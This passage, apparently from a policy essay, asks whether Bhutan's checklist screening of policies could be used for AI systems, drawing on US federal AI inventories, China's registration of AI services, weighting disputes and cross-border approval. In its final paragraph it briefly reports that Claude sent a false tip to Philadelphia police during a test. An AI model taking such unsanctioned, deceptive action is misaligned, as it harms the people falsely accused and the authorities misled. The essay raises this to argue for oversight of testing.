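Size alone explains little about whether Bhutan's screening would work elsewhere, though an obvious objection to copying it is that Bhutan has fewer people than many cities. A small country may have few proposals to screen, ministries that all answer to one prime minister, people who want much the same things, and a civil service with no time for anything longer than a checklist. A large country could have some of these features without the others.

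### Ten proposals a year

*Towards environmental assessment of policy in Bhutan* forecast eight to ten policy proposals a year, but only about 20 new policies for the whole five-year plan that began in 2013, so ten a year is probably a high estimate. If ten proposals a year each went through both screenings, with 15 people in each, they would produce 300 score sheets, or 6,600 scores on the list of 22 variables. If each sheet took one working day, including reading the draft and writing the reasons, the work would take 300 days a year, or about 1.4 full-time jobs.

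The American government has far more AI systems than Bhutan had policies. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 3,611 use cases in the latest federal inventory, each of which is one application of AI by one agency. The table applies Bhutan's procedure to them, using 30 score sheets per system and 220 working days per year.

| | Number | Score sheets | Full-time jobs |
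|---|---|---|---|
| Bhutan's policy proposals, per year | 10 | 300 | 1.4 |
| All uses in the 2025 US inventory | 3,611 | 108,330 | 492 |
| "High-impact" uses only | 445 | 13,350 | 61 |

The workload in the second row is large but not impossible. The federal government has about two million civilian employees, so 492 jobs would be one in every 4,000. Bhutan's 1.4 jobs were about one in every 23,000 of its civil service jobs. The United States would have to commit a share of its staff five or six times as large, which is a matter of cost and priorities. It would also have to find outside participants for thousands of panels, which could be harder than finding the officials.

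The comparison is rough, partly because Bhutan's figure is a yearly rate and the inventory is a total at one point in time. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of the uses, about half. Some of the growth since 2024 also comes from better reporting. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* says that NASA's reported uses rose from 18 to 425 without any major change in how it used AI.

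The US federal AI inventory leaves out the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) calls it "impracticable" to report every use of off-the-shelf commercial AI individually, so agencies may certify many of these uses in groups. Yet more than three-quarters of the large agencies reported giving at least one major chatbot to 10,000 or more employees. Some of the most widely used systems may therefore have the least detailed entries.

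### Sorting before screening

Sorting the systems by risk cuts the work by almost nine-tenths, as the last row of the table shows. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counts 445 high-impact uses, 12.3 per cent of the total. A government could reserve the full panel for these and use a short questionnaire for the rest.

The outcome then depends on how uses are sorted, and the United States sorts them by whether the AI's output is a "principal basis" for a serious decision. Agencies decided that 110 uses normally presumed to be high-impact were not, and many said the AI was not the principal basis for the decision. Valerie Wirtschafter, a fellow at Brookings, told FedScoop that this definition was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's policy, suggested asking whether the AI is part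 of the decision-making process, because officials can answer that much more easily.

The category may be narrowing in practice. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside it, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). A program that summarises applications for a busy recruiter could determine who gets an interview without officially being the principal basis for the decision.

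Avoiding mistakes of this kind takes little extra work. Adding all 110 disputed uses to the full screen would raise the work from 61 full-time jobs to 76. Friedler's wider test would add more, but a government that had already cut the work by over 400 full-time jobs through sorting could still give doubtful cases the full screen.

Systems put in the right category are not always properly assessed either. Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information about how the agency was managing the risks. The agencies had only 445 systems to describe between them, so the number of systems hardly excuses the omissions.

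### One prime minister

Bhutan's ministries could not take a rejected draft elsewhere, because the prime minister headed both the Commission and the Cabinet. A ministry that disliked its score also had few allies to call on. The BTI, a German foundation's regular assessment of political and economic change around the world, finds no active domestic veto players in Bhutan. The political elite is small and loyal to the king, and there is no labour movement or powerful business lobby.

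A private AI developer in another country can release a model that people in Bhutan can use over the internet, and no Bhutanese minister can order the developer to revise it.

China's example suggests that the power to refuse matters more than a small population. China has about 1.4 billion people, yet its internet regulator had accepted 1,245 generative AI services under its compulsory filing system by 31 October 2026, including 133 in September and October, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 748 at the end of 2025, so the regulator has accepted about 50 a month this year.

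China also keeps the volume down by leaving apps built on an accepted model to local offices, which had registered 955 of them by the end of October. This matters because 55,000 generative AI companies started up there in the first half of 2026, according to MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* (2026), and many of them presumably build on someone else's model. But an app built on a safe model can still be harmful, for instance by encouraging lonely people to keep talking to it.

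Apple's experience shows how this authority can delay a foreign company's products. Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for Apple's phones and computers, came out in other countries in 2024. In July 2026, *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (Tate, 2026) reported that Apple would work with the Chinese firms Baidu and Alibaba to offer the features in China. *Alibaba AI models cleared for use in Apple Intelligence in China* (Tate, 2026) noted that they had still not reached users in mainland China by the middle of October. The next day Tim Cook, Apple's executive chairman, said that China had approved the features and that a test version would follow later that month, without the AI-powered version of the voice assistant Siri.

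Commercial negotiations may explain part of the delay. But the government could enforce its decision by attaching the AI check to a licence Apple already needed. China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the industry ministry's licence record for Apple's new folding phone now includes a filing number for the AI model on the device.

Bhutan could use the same procedure to screen AI systems, but it could not put the same pressure on foreign developers as on its own ministries. Being small made the ministries easier for the government to control, but it would make a foreign developer harder to control, because the developer would have less revenue to lose by staying out. Suppose an application for approval costs $2 million to prepare and each user brings in $5 a year. A company with 200 million users would take in that much in less than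 a day. With 200,000 users, a large share of Bhutan's population, it would need two years and might decide not to apply.

A single authority also has a drawback, because whoever can refuse a system can choose the values it must meet. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) describes political requirements as increasingly part of the design and operation of Chinese AI systems. Bhutan's tool has a milder form of this drawback, since a few officials and researchers chose its variables and decided to weight them equally.

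### Whose weights?

Tshiteem conceded to Batra that GNH is harder in a "bigger, more diverse, less homogenous country", though he thought its nine domains described shared interests. He may be right about the domains, since nearly everyone wants health, an income, time with their family and a culture they recognise as their own. But people who agree on the whole list can still disagree about how much of one thing they would give up for another, and calculating a total score requires deciding that.

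Let sᵢ be the score on variable i, and wᵢ the weight that variable deserves. A proposal passes when

Σ wᵢ(sᵢ − 3) ≥ 0.

Bhutan's form gives every criterion a weight of 1. This assumes that a point gained on income makes up for a point lost on culture, for herders, civil servants and monks alike.

Suppose a government plans an AI tutor for rural schools that speaks only the majority's language. For simplicity, suppose also that the form has only four variables. Everyone on the panel agrees that children would learn more, families would eventually earn more, and parents would have more free time, but the minority's children would lose touch with their own language and customs.

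| Variable | Score | Points with equal weights | Points if culture counts double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Living standards | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Time use | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Culture | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| **Total** | | **13** | **14** |
| **Threshold** | | **12** | **15** |

The tutor passes with equal weights and fails once culture's weight goes above 1.5. A longer pilot or a better study would not settle which weight to use, because nobody has made a mistake about the facts.

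Averaging the panel's views would not settle it fairly either. If majority members give culture a weight of 1, minority members give it 2, and three of the 15 panel members come from the minority, the average weight is 1.2 and the tutor passes. The minority would need eight seats to stop it. A government with a diverse population could instead calculate the result under each group's weights and, if the tutor passes under one group's and fails under another's, have elected leaders make the choice openly. It could also have the tutor teach in both languages, which is cheaper for software than for a school that has to hire another teacher.

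### How much did people in Bhutan agree?

According to Schroeder's interviews, described earlier, much of the success of Bhutan's policies comes from shared values. But the government had spent decades narrowing the range of people who took part. Since the 1980s its "One Nation, One People" policy has promoted a uniform religious and cultural identity. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, thousands of Lhotshampas, Nepali-speaking Bhutanese who mostly lived in the south, fled or were expelled.

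Bhutan News Network's *Rights Groups Urge Nepal and Bhutan to Address Refugee Crisis* (2026) reports that eight countries took in more than 113,500 Bhutanese refugees between 2007 and 2016, and that several thousand are still in Nepal. Some of these people were born in the refugee camps, but the number resettled equals about a sixth of Bhutan's population in the 2005 census. When the government introduced the screening tool in 2008, many of the people most likely to question its idea of Bhutanese culture were in camps abroad.

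The Lhotshampas who stayed may also have had trouble getting onto a panel. The BTI describes policy towards them as discriminatory. The panels consisted largely of officials, and people who fail to get a security clearance can be kept out of jobs, higher education and business. Groups that work on refugees or human rights cannot operate legally in Bhutan, so they could hardly have served as the outside stakeholders that the 2014 rules required. According to Human Rights Watch, Bhutan still holds 28 political prisoners.

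The form could miss this kind of harm. Its equity row is about income groups, so a policy that hurt one ethnic group without changing the distribution of income would get a 3 on that row. An evaluator who suspected such an effect would have had little evidence to check it with, since the 2017 census did not collect data on language, ethnicity or religion.

The expulsion of the Lhotshampas weakens the claim that the scoring worked because Bhutanese people agreed. Some of that agreement may have come from leaving out people who didn't. The expulsion happened long before the tool existed, so it doesn't show that officials used the tool against them. A more diverse country would see more arguments over weights, but its officials would at least know that they had to choose them.

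### Who would do the work

Bhutan used a checklist partly because it lacked the resources for anything better. By 2012 it had completed only two full strategic assessments, one for a hydropower project and one for an industrial estate, and neither covered a national policy. *Towards environmental assessment of policy in Bhutan* says in a footnote that the screening tool had "limitations" in getting ministries to build environmental and other shared concerns into their policies. The Commission planned to train its staff in another quick method, because the rules gave it very little time to respond to a draft.

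A richer country should therefore be careful about copying the tool's simplicity. Having fifteen people read a document for a day was a sensible compromise for a civil service of about 31,000. A government with more money could also pay someone to test an AI system that sorts asylum claims.

The United States has plenty of officials to fill in forms, but it could run short of people who can test whether the answers are right. If two specialists each spent ten working days on each of the 445 high-impact American uses, the work would take 8,900 days, or about 40 full-time jobs. Brookings found that the federal government had advertised only 160 full-time jobs explicitly requiring AI expertise since the start of 2025. Contractors had a part in 72 per cent of the systems in operation whose origin was known, so an agency might have to ask the firm that built a system to explain it.

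In Bhutan too, digital technology was changing faster than the government could understand its effects, Rabsel Dorji wrote in *A Civil Service for the Future* in about 2021. He thought this gap had already made officials too inclined to regulate, and he proposed sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under supervision, rather than more screening. Since then Bhutan has lost many of its senior civil servants, partly because of performance tests that the government introduced in 2022, according to the Bertelsmann Transformation Index.

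An approver also has to last longer than the government that created it. Bhutan's Commission disappeared in a reorganisation. The lack of veto players had helped it resist ministries, but also meant that nobody could easily defend it.

American experience suggests that putting a requirement into law helps it last. An executive order first required the federal AI inventory in 2020. Congress later put the requirement into statute, and the inventory has survived two changes of president. The definition of a risky system was only in memoranda, and the current administration replaced it. Brookings could match just over 1,000 uses between the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of these, 32 had lost their high-risk label, including nine that the Department of Justice used for law enforcement, and eight had gained one. Most risky systems kept the label, so the change was modest, but an administration could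 have exempted many more with just another memorandum.

### Approval across borders

The nearest international substitutes for the authority of Bhutan's prime minister are agreements between regulators and the conditions each country sets for access to its market, since no world government is about to fill that role.

With mutual recognition, one country accepts another's approval, so a small state could avoid testing every model itself. Similarly, within China, a local office that registers an app already relies on the national regulator's earlier decision about the model. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* explains that products must also prominently display the model's name and its filing or registration number. A similar number recognized across borders would let an official in Bhutan look up who had tested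 a chatbot and for what.

The danger is that developers would look for the easiest regulator. Suppose ten countries recognise each other's approvals, and each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly approving a particular dangerous system. If their mistakes are independent and the developer can apply to all of them, the chance that at least one says yes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40.

The risk has risen from 5 per cent to 40 per cent. The countries could prevent this by assigning each developer to one regulator, or by agreeing that one country's refusal applies in all of them, as an approval does. But then one overly cautious regulator could keep a useful system out of all ten countries.

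Common standards are easier to agree on, because each country still makes its own decision. Regulators could use the same test for whether a chatbot reveals private records, and a developer would only have to run it once. This works best for questions whose answer does not depend on local values. Bhutan could learn a good deal about leaks from a test in Canada, but much less about whether families in a Himalayan village would spend less time together, and nothing about how much that should count. Countries could therefore share the measurements and still choose their own weights and pass marks.

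Enforcing standards on foreign developers depends mostly on control over a market. Apple, for example, accepted a long wait for China's market. Small countries might gain similar influence by acting together, since a developer that could ignore 200,000 users in one country might not ignore 20 million in thirty. Bhutan could also adopt the decisions of India, its larger neighbour, which accounts for more than 80 per cent of its foreign trade. If India required approval, a developer that wanted the Indian market would probably have it already. But by adopting India's decisions, Bhutan would also accept the weight India gives each criterion.

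Restricting market access has little effect on the use of a model that anyone can download. A country can still stop a hospital or a bank from using such a model, because those organisations need the government's permission to operate, but it can't do much about a person with a powerful computer at home.

Refusing to let a model be sold also does not protect a country from the developer's own tests. Claude sent a false tip to the police in Philadelphia during a test, and barring Anthropic from selling the model there would not have prevented it. Only the country where a developer works can readily inspect its laboratories before a model goes on sale anywhere. For the largest American developers, other countries therefore depend on what the US Congress decides about testing before internal use, although their citizens have no vote on it.
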